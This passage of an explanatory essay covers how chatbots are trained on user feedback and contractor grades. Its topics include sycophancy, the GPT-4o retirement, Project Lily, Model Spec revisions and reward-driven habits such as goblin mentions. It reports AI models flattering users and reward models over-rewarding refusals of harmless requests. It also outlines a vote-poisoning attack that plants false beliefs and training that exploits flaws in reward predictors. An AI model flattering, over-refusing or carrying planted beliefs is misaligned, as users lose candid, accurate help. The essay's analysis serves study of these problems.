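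The gains were modest for most models. After training on 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7% and did slightly worse on difficult coding and mathematics prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to make the model break its rules.

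### Complaints about refusals

Users also complain when a chatbot is right to refuse them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such complaints matter. They used a language model to turn users' reactions in WildChat into about 186,000 ratings, then trained a reward model on them. This model performed about as well as conventional reward models overall, and better on a test designed to catch models that judge by length or style. With the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many people produced a better reward model.

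Before training, the researchers had corrected about 572 ratings in which a user had objected to an appropriate refusal. These were only 0.3% of the data, but leaving out the correction had a large effect on their smaller reward model:

| Test | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is sensitive | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers a helpful reply when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

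The correction therefore trained the reward model to give proper refusals higher scores, but made it worse at identifying requests that deserved an answer. A developer who checked only the first test would miss the second effect.

### Planting false claims through votes

Someone could also use a few hundred ratings to change a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of votes from one user with no special access could make a small open model accept false claims after training. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

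The attack's success depended more on the number of malicious votes than on their share of the data. The researchers suggest that honest votes offer little protection because most are about other subjects and so don't contradict the false claim. By contrast, dishonest annotators whose votes are spread across ordinary comparisons must outvote the honest ones to reverse a preference.

The effect was much weaker in realistic use. The model often picked the false claim when it had to choose between two statements, but seldom repeated it in open-ended answers unless malicious votes made up a large part of the training data. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback and could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. They informed major AI companies of the problem. A company can look for unusual voting patterns. It can also limit how much any one account contributes, as OpenAI did with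 customers' prompts for InstructGPT.

### Which uses of feedback worked

No study has compared all these uses on the same chatbot, but the experiments suggest why some were safer than others. When predicted approval is rewarded directly, training can push the model to exploit any mistake in the prediction. Han and colleagues saw no obvious exploitation at a weight of 0.1, so a small weight may be tolerable, though farewells had already become almost three times as common. They suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that a cheerful goodbye that ignores the user's question isn't rewarded.

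Ranking candidates changes a model's behaviour less than reinforcement learning does, because the developer can only choose among replies the model already writes. If one reply in a thousand contains a needless farewell and the developer picks the best of eight, at most about eight in a thousand of the chosen replies will contain one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in the earlier example of a friendly ending it multiplied the odds by 55.

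Repeating the selection weakens this protection. Han and colleagues also picked the best of only four replies at a time, but they did so over roughly 10,000 training steps as the chatbot changed, so small increases could build on one another. The CharacterFlywheel team rebuilt its set of chosen replies once for each new version, and annotators' comparisons remained the main reward. Its experiments don't show how much the users' signals added.

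Filtering works only as well as the model that does the judging. Jin and colleagues' reward model made written corrections useful because it could compare each rewrite with the original and drop the worse one. GPT-4o-mini could detect encouragement to take drugs, but it often missed a chatbot quietly steering someone away from a booking. A filter is least reliable when the user has been misled in a way that the judge can't detect either.

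Some services can also check what users do after a conversation. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant on logs from a shopping service. They first rewarded it for ranking the product a customer later bought near the top of its list, then trained it on customers' complaints and requests for changes. They report better recommendations than with other methods. A pleasant tone alone is less likely to persuade a customer to buy something than to give a reply a heart, although customers can still regret what they buy. Most conversations with ChatGPT leave no comparable record of whether the advice worked.

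## May 2025 to February 2026: changes after the rollback and a new push for user signals

When OpenAI explained the failed GPT-4o update, it promised to change how it tests and launches models. In its first explanation, on 29 April 2025, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It made further promises on 2 May, the most important of which was to hold back a model for behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

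| Promise | Public evidence that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | No known case of a blocked launch |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Results for GPT-5 in August 2025, but none in the safety report on ChatGPT's August 2026 models |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | Unclear |
| Rely more on hands-on testing | Clinicians reviewed replies in October 2025, but their influence on launch decisions is unknown |
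| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | No published measure |
| Announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations | Mixed: OpenAI has published declines in test results, but GPT-4o vanished without warning in August 2025 |

OpenAI might never announce that it had blocked a launch, so the absence of a known case proves little. It also planned early testing by volunteers only "in some cases".

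OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues about a change more directly related to the April failure. It had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence on later models. It hasn't published the weights it gives to feedback, so outsiders can't check how much changed.

### Lower sycophancy scores for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes a new reward signal. OpenAI scored how sycophantic the model's replies were in conversations like those in ordinary use, and used the score in training. In April, OpenAI had changed the system prompt as an emergency fix, but it now said that changing the prompt has less effect than further training.

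The earlier invented example of a poor business plan shows how such a signal could work. With less weight on the main signal, the flattering reply scored 0.87 and the candid one 0.85. Suppose OpenAI adds a penalty for sycophancy with a weight of 0.2, and the flattering reply scores 0.8 for sycophancy and the candid one 0.1. The flattering reply's total falls to 0.71 and the candid one's to 0.83. With β still at 0.05, the share of flattering replies falls from 60% to 8%. A company could therefore keep rewarding users' approval and still get a mostly candid model, as long as the sycophancy score is accurate.

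OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o in two ways:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in how often sycophancy appeared in live traffic | – | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users | Not given |

The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad reply. It compared how the models handled the same difficult messages, but didn't measure how often users encounter sycophancy. The live measurement used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, so it covered real requests. But OpenAI gave only the relative change, so the share of sycophantic replies to free users could have fallen from 10% with GPT-4o to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

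OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score, so a better result on a similar score is partly to be expected. OpenAI didn't say whether it used the same scoring method for the training reward and the tests. If it did, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the method detects while keeping subtler kinds, which the live measurement would also miss.

### Clinicians as judges

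A model can flatter people less and still respond badly to someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October update to GPT-5 for such conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed. Some wrote ideal replies, as InstructGPT's annotators had done, and some rated replies from different models or advised on the standards. OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to make clear that ChatGPT should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress.

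OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Area | Clinicians: undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Live traffic: undesired replies compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated test: desired replies, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | −39% (677 replies) | −65% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −52% (630 replies) | −65% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | −42% (507 replies) | About −80% | 50% → 97% |

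The clinicians judged replies in difficult conversations, and their column compares the new model with GPT-4o. The other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the clinicians' smaller percentages don't mean they were stricter. OpenAI used language models to grade the automated test.

The August version of GPT-5 had done well on sycophancy but gave the desired reply in only 27% of the test's difficult mental health conversations, so the two tests evidently measure different things. The 27% also understates how well the model did in ordinary use, because OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. In its system card for GPT-5.1, the next version, OpenAI described its offline conversations as close to a "worst case", usually very long and already containing bad replies from earlier models. When a company chooses test cases because an old model failed them,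 a new model will tend to look better even if it is no better overall.

Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, about as often as InstructGPT's annotators had agreed. Medical training evidently doesn't eliminate disagreement, although the clinicians were judging much harder cases.

The live figures depend on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be 560,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. It estimated that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a detector found everyone with signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would flag about 7 people correctly and 10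 by mistake among 10,000 users. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates could change considerably.

### Tests of the 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that took over everyday ChatGPT conversations in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. Neither do the safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy, but these reports don't show whether GPT-5's improvement lasted.

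The August card does cover distress. In these tests, simulated users steer long conversations towards trouble and adapt to what the model writes. The score is the percentage of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies:

| Area | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
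| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The 2025 percentages came from different tests, so they are not comparable with these. Between June and August 2026, however, Sol's share of messages that broke the self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this increase statistically significant but released the model. It explained that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

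In May 2025, OpenAI had promised that imperfect measurements would be enough to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The August decision seems to conflict with that promise, although this time the live tests counted bad replies, whereas before the April 2025 failure they had measured what users liked. Live tests can still miss a rare problem. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the rate of unsafe replies to those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, the count would rise from 5 to 10, which could easily be due to chance.

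In the August card, OpenAI also reports using user feedback to test factual accuracy. It collected conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and a grading model with web access checked the facts in the tested models' answers, so a model couldn't score better by being pleasant. Sol's rate of factual errors was about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and Luna's was about 30% lower.

### Users ask for GPT-4o back

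When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable", and many users found it cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited its warmth with helping them through anxiety and depression.

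Altman announced within three days that GPT-4o would return, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. He said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on, and that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology. Another user told him on Reddit that the bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as a measure of its success.

### Do people prefer sycophantic replies?

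Whether such bonds are a sign of success depends partly on whether people can tell good advice from flattering advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using questions about personal conflicts, where nobody can look up the answer. They ran two experiments, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

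The team first measured how often AI models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models, and half got a critical one. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed average ratings on a seven-point scale:

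| Rating | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more, and often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

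A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports the idea that a chatbot could be friendly without distorting people's judgment, but also means a colder tone would not make sycophantic advice safe. When participants were told that a reply came from an AI, they rated it lower than a reply they believed a person had written, but it influenced them just as much.

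The preference for sycophantic replies was modest. A rough estimate, based on the margin of error in the live chats, is that a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation would be rated higher in quality than a randomly chosen critical one 59% of the time. Training could turn this preference, like the slight preference for a friendly ending, into a near-constant habit unless other reward signals prevented it.

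The study compared flattering replies only with ones that disapproved of what the user had done, so the results don't show whether people would also prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured people's intentions after one session, so they can't show whether anyone's relationships suffered or whether users tire of constant agreement.

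### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo that declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that work on advertising and AI agents would be delayed. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman also wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November.

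Altman's first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". OpenAI had kept using these signals after April. GPT-5 has a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and measurements of whether answers are correct. Choosing between models is a more limited use of feedback than changing what a model writes, but a router trained on preferences could still send people to the model that pleases them most.

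According to Schechner and colleagues' account of the memo, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now use such training to attract users. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and mirror a user's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this feature worsened some users' mental health problems.

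An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company carefully balances "user feedback with expert review", along with safety systems and extensive testing. She added that this lets OpenAI make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. Her statement doesn't contradict the memo, because a company can get more from user signals by removing biased votes or using the signals to find errors, as well as by giving them more weight. But the memo's example of success is first place on LM Arena, which rewards replies that people prefer in an immediate choice between two. That is hard to reconcile with the promise to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

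OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month, after executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. The Journal's account doesn't show that those employees were worried about sycophancy or safety, so the episode is weak evidence about whether behaviour problems could now block a launch.

### Retiring GPT-4o

In an October 2025 question-and-answer session, Altman promised that paying adults would keep GPT-4o, at least for now. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT in 15 days. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

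The 0.1% understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model again for each new chat. If one ChatGPT user in twenty had such a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The Journal article in To Vima notes that 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. As a further reason for the decision, it reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

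More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, which felt cruel to some users who considered themselves in a relationship with it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use it through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun to build their own versions.

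This loyalty may show that people knew what helped them. They had used GPT-4o for months and tried its replacement, so they could compare the two. Paying for a model and selecting it every time takes more commitment than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users can also see results that no annotator sees, such as a finished story or a repaired friendship. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, told the Journal that her GPT-4o companion had made her more confident and comfortable. OpenAI accepted that some subscribers needed the model for creative work.

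The other reading is that training had separated what people approved of from what was good for them. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices, so users could be expected to like it. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor who sits on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Journal that the model "kept a lot of people glued to it", which could be harmful. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to make amends, and many thought it objective. Someone given such advice could sincerely report that a chatbot had helped, even if it had not.

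The petitions can't settle the matter, because people whom GPT-4o had harmed were unlikely to sign them. The lawsuits have the opposite bias. A better test would be to randomly assign willing subscribers to GPT-4o or a newer model and follow their health and relationships for several months, but OpenAI has published no such comparison. Both readings may be right about different people, or about different uses by the same person. A writer can judge whether GPT-4o helped to finish a story much more easily than someone in a quarrel can judge a chatbot that keeps telling them they are right.

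## 2026: contractors grade real chats against written standards

Besides collecting feedback from users' clicks, OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats and grade possible replies against written rules. Cox revealed this programme, Project Lily, in September 2026 from internal documents and real prompts, and reported that hundreds of people worked on it.

Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, describes what a contractor does with each prompt:

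1. Read the prompt that a real user typed.
2. Write a short summary of what the user seems to want.
3. Read four replies to the prompt.
4. Mark at least three passages in each reply and explain why each one works or doesn't.
5. Score each reply from 1, meaning useless, to 7, meaning that it could hardly be better.

The summary can show why two contractors disagree. Suppose a user asks whether to withdraw a wedding invitation from a sister who hasn't answered. One contractor may write that the user wants help with a difficult message, and another that the user wants to be talked out of sending it. They will probably score the same reply differently. InstructGPT's form did not include such a summary.

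With four replies, a contractor must comment on at least 12 passages per prompt. This makes it harder to get by with random clicks, and gives the reviewers who look for AI-written work text to examine. The comments also show which part of a reply lowered its score, since a 3 alone could mean a wrong answer or too many emojis.

OpenAI could also turn the scores into comparisons. Four replies scored 6, 4, 4 and 2 give five comparisons and one tie, and a stricter contractor who scored them 5, 3, 3 and 1 would give the same five.

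### What contractors mark down

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) and Miranda list the main faults:

- **Not answering the prompt.** Contractors first check whether the reply does what the user asked.
- **Sycophancy.**
- **Claims of human experience.** ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".
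- **"AI-speak".** Replies should sound natural, without too much of the wording that people associate with chatbots.
- **Condescension.**
- **Emojis that don't suit the conversation.** OpenAI's guide uses an excess of them as an example of a typical fault.

Users might well reward some of these faults, even though they lower the score under Project Lily's rules. For example, the chatbot has never had a job, but someone who has just lost theirs may find "I know what that's like" comforting and click thumbs-up.

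According to Tech Times UK, other teams deal with threats of harm and self-harm, and contractors don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A reply could therefore score well even if it contains a plausible false statement. Training a model on these scores alone would do little to make it accurate on difficult facts, but this need not be a problem if OpenAI combines them with a separate measure of accuracy.

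The documents don't make clear which model wrote the replies, how many contractors grade the same prompt, or what OpenAI does with the results. OpenAI could use the scores just to compare finished models, to choose examples for fine-tuning, or to train a reward model, which it chose not to do with InstructGPT's scores. Cox reports that the contractors' work is meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, which fits all three uses. So nobody outside OpenAI can yet trace a particular change in ChatGPT to Project Lily.

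### What contractors can see

The contractors don't see usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a summary of the user's "memories" appears above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live. It could help a contractor judge whether a reply suits the user, but it also reveals more about the user than the conversation does.

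OpenAI says it first removes personal information with Privacy Filter, a small language model that finds private details in text and sorts them into eight categories. *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, an article from Bloomberg Tax, reports that OpenAI uses a specially trained version in its own work. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and may remove too little from text with little context, such as a short chat.

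Even a filter that caught every name and address would leave some people recognisable. If a user mentions being the only vet on a small island, going through a divorce and treating a particular illness, a neighbour would know who it was without a name.

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading their conversations. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells them, the company didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's policy allows this access unless the user has opted out, so the dispute is mostly about whether the company has made that clear enough. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, and according to Constantin it does so for users who have opted in.

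Removing usernames may not be enough under European law. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them. The case concerned an EU banking authority, so the court did not consider whether OpenAI's help page and policy were adequate.

### Applying a rule instead of stating a preference

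OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces an example from the Model Spec that shows how a written standard changes a grader's job. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. One reply supplies the plan, while the other first insists on discussing the ethics of the business. OpenAI counts the second reply as a violation because the model should assume good intentions and not judge the user.

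Suppose 60% of graders personally prefer the reply that raises ethical questions. If OpenAI asks which reply they like better, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that reply a reward 0.41 higher. If OpenAI instead asks them to apply the rule, and 90% do so correctly, the plain business plan gets a reward 2.2 higher. Changing the question teaches the model the opposite behaviour, even though the graders' views on tobacco stay the same.

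Now that graders apply a rule instead of stating their preferences, the 10% who chose otherwise are making a mistake rather than expressing a different taste. OpenAI can respond by retraining the graders or rewording the rule. A rule can also supply known answers, which makes golden tasks easier to write and gives two graders a better basis for agreement than the length of a response.

But high agreement among graders shows only that a rule is clear. It doesn't show whether users, or the graders themselves, think the rule is good. If OpenAI had written that ChatGPT must always discuss the ethics of tobacco, careful graders would have agreed just as often, and the model would have learned to lecture users.

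Graders still rely on their own taste where the rules are vague or conflict. When a user's dog has died, for instance, "I know what that's like" is a false claim of experience, but a stock condolence might count as AI-speak, so the grader has to decide how much each fault matters. One contractor complained to Cox that Project Lily's instructions kept changing and often clashed, according to Tech Times UK. Changing the rules can also distort training if OpenAI pools old and new grades. A cheerful reply full of emojis might get a 6 one month and a 3 the next, and a reward model that isn't given the grades' dates would learn to score such replies at about 4.5, which matches neither version of the rules.

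### Who writes the standard

When OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, it intended researchers and annotators to use the document as guidelines for RLHF, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. Parts of the Spec came from documents the company already used for that purpose, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. By March 2026, OpenAI described the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

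The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever the user wants. Most of the rest are defaults of two strengths. The model can depart from a default on tone or style when the context suggests it, so a grader might accept emojis in reply to someone who uses them constantly. It can set aside firmer defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only when explicitly instructed to. The model should stay objective even if a user seems to hope for agreement, but it should generally insult a user who asks to be insulted for fun. A grader therefore has to read the conversation before deciding whether a sentence is a fault.

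Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and dozens of people have written parts of it. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams approve the final text. OpenAI also takes suggestions from the public and says many changes have come from them. So when contractors apply a standard like this, OpenAI's employees have already made most of the important choices, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged about InstructGPT.

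A published standard has a clear advantage over a reward model trained on raters' taste, because people can read it and object. They can see that ChatGPT should help with a tobacco company's business plan, a choice they could not have found in thousands of comparisons by 40 contractors. But the public document is only part of what graders use. OpenAI writes that the Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction, and the company has not published Project Lily's guide, so outsiders can't check how closely it matches the Spec. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, also found little independent guidance for developers writing such documents.

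### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, about six weeks after Cox's report, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of the style rules and added guidance on using past chats and memories. The model is still not supposed to tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

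The new text also addresses the weakness of users' clicks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities matter most. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out the likely consequences and help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision.

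This standard is hard to grade against because neither the user nor the contractor knows yet whether the user will regret the email. The contractor can more easily check whether the reply mentioned the consequences, but a reply can do that without helping.

Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help a reader or a model with difficult cases. This is a serious fault for graders, who would agree on the obvious cases anyway. He also criticises OpenAI for removing passages about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he thinks it wrongly treated as matters of style.

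With fewer rules on style, graders need either more detailed private instructions or more freedom to judge. It is unclear which OpenAI chose for Project Lily, or whether it changed the contractors' guide at all. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec.

### Language models as graders

A language model can also apply a written rule to every reply the chatbot generates during training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this at OpenAI. Some annotators had preferred replies about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline number, which was useless to people in other countries. Correcting such a preference can require paying for new comparisons.

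The team instead broke the desired behaviour into simple statements about a reply, such as "it contains a brief apology" or "it judges the user". A language model estimated whether each statement was true. Each statement had a weight, and the team added the weighted total to the ordinary reward model's score. Suppose the reward model gives a scolding refusal 1.2 and a polite one 1.0. If judging the user subtracts 0.5, the scolding refusal falls to 0.7 and the polite one scores higher. When the policy changes, developers can edit the statements and weights without asking annotators to repeat their work.

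In 2025, OpenAI likewise gave sycophancy its own score in GPT-5's training, rewarding the model for avoiding it. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher checked each one. A language model then judges whether a reply complies, using a short note on what matters in that case. Under the note for one prompt, the ideal reply is a single haiku and anything else fails.

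Under that note, a good haiku followed by a friendly offer to write another would fail, even if most people liked the offer. OpenAI found that the notes made the grading model's verdicts more accurate and took little human work, although in theory the model should need only the Spec. People still influence the result, but they now do it by writing and checking the questions instead of comparing the replies.

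OpenAI reports that its models have followed the Spec more closely over time, although a small part of the improvement comes from testing older models against newer rules. The tests use only a few examples for each rule. OpenAI tests sycophancy, truthfulness and style separately.

An AI grader is cheap and consistent, but it also repeats its mistakes. If three people each misjudge a reply 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is wrong about 10% of the time. Running one model three times helps much less if it misapplies the rule, because it will probably make the same error each time. When the grader's verdict is also the reward, training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the grader wrongly approves.

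### How goblins spread through GPT-5's successors

A reward can also teach a habit that nobody wrote into the standard. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began to check for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, but the habit became much more noticeable a few months later in GPT-5.4.

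This time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it produced about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt could explain some of this, but OpenAI also suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare replies that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score replies containing either word higher. An unbiased reward would have done so in about half. The figure doesn't measure how large the bias was in any one dataset.

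OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if they had tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy replies, they might also have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% of other replies. Both kinds of reply come from the same parameters, so training on one can change the other.

The habit can also spread through reused data. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on replies that earlier models wrote, or includes such replies in its comparison data. If the reward makes goblins more common in those replies, the next model learns to imitate them and starts its own reinforcement learning with a stronger habit. If each round tripled the rate, for example, a word that appeared in one reply in 10,000 would appear in 27 in 10,000 after three rounds. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data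 for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused in the same way, but that most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI then removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress these mentions.

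The evidence for the reward's role is strong, although OpenAI did not report training a second model without it to see whether the goblins disappeared. OpenAI does not say that human raters caused the habit, or whether the Nerdy reward came from people's judgments, a language model applying written criteria, or both. An outsider who saw only the finished model might have blamed the annotators, as some people blamed African annotators for "delve", but OpenAI could also examine the rewards and the training data.

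A contractor who grades one prompt at a time would have had little chance of catching the problem, which was how often goblins appeared across all of ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, so a high score might have been fair. OpenAI found the problem by counting words.
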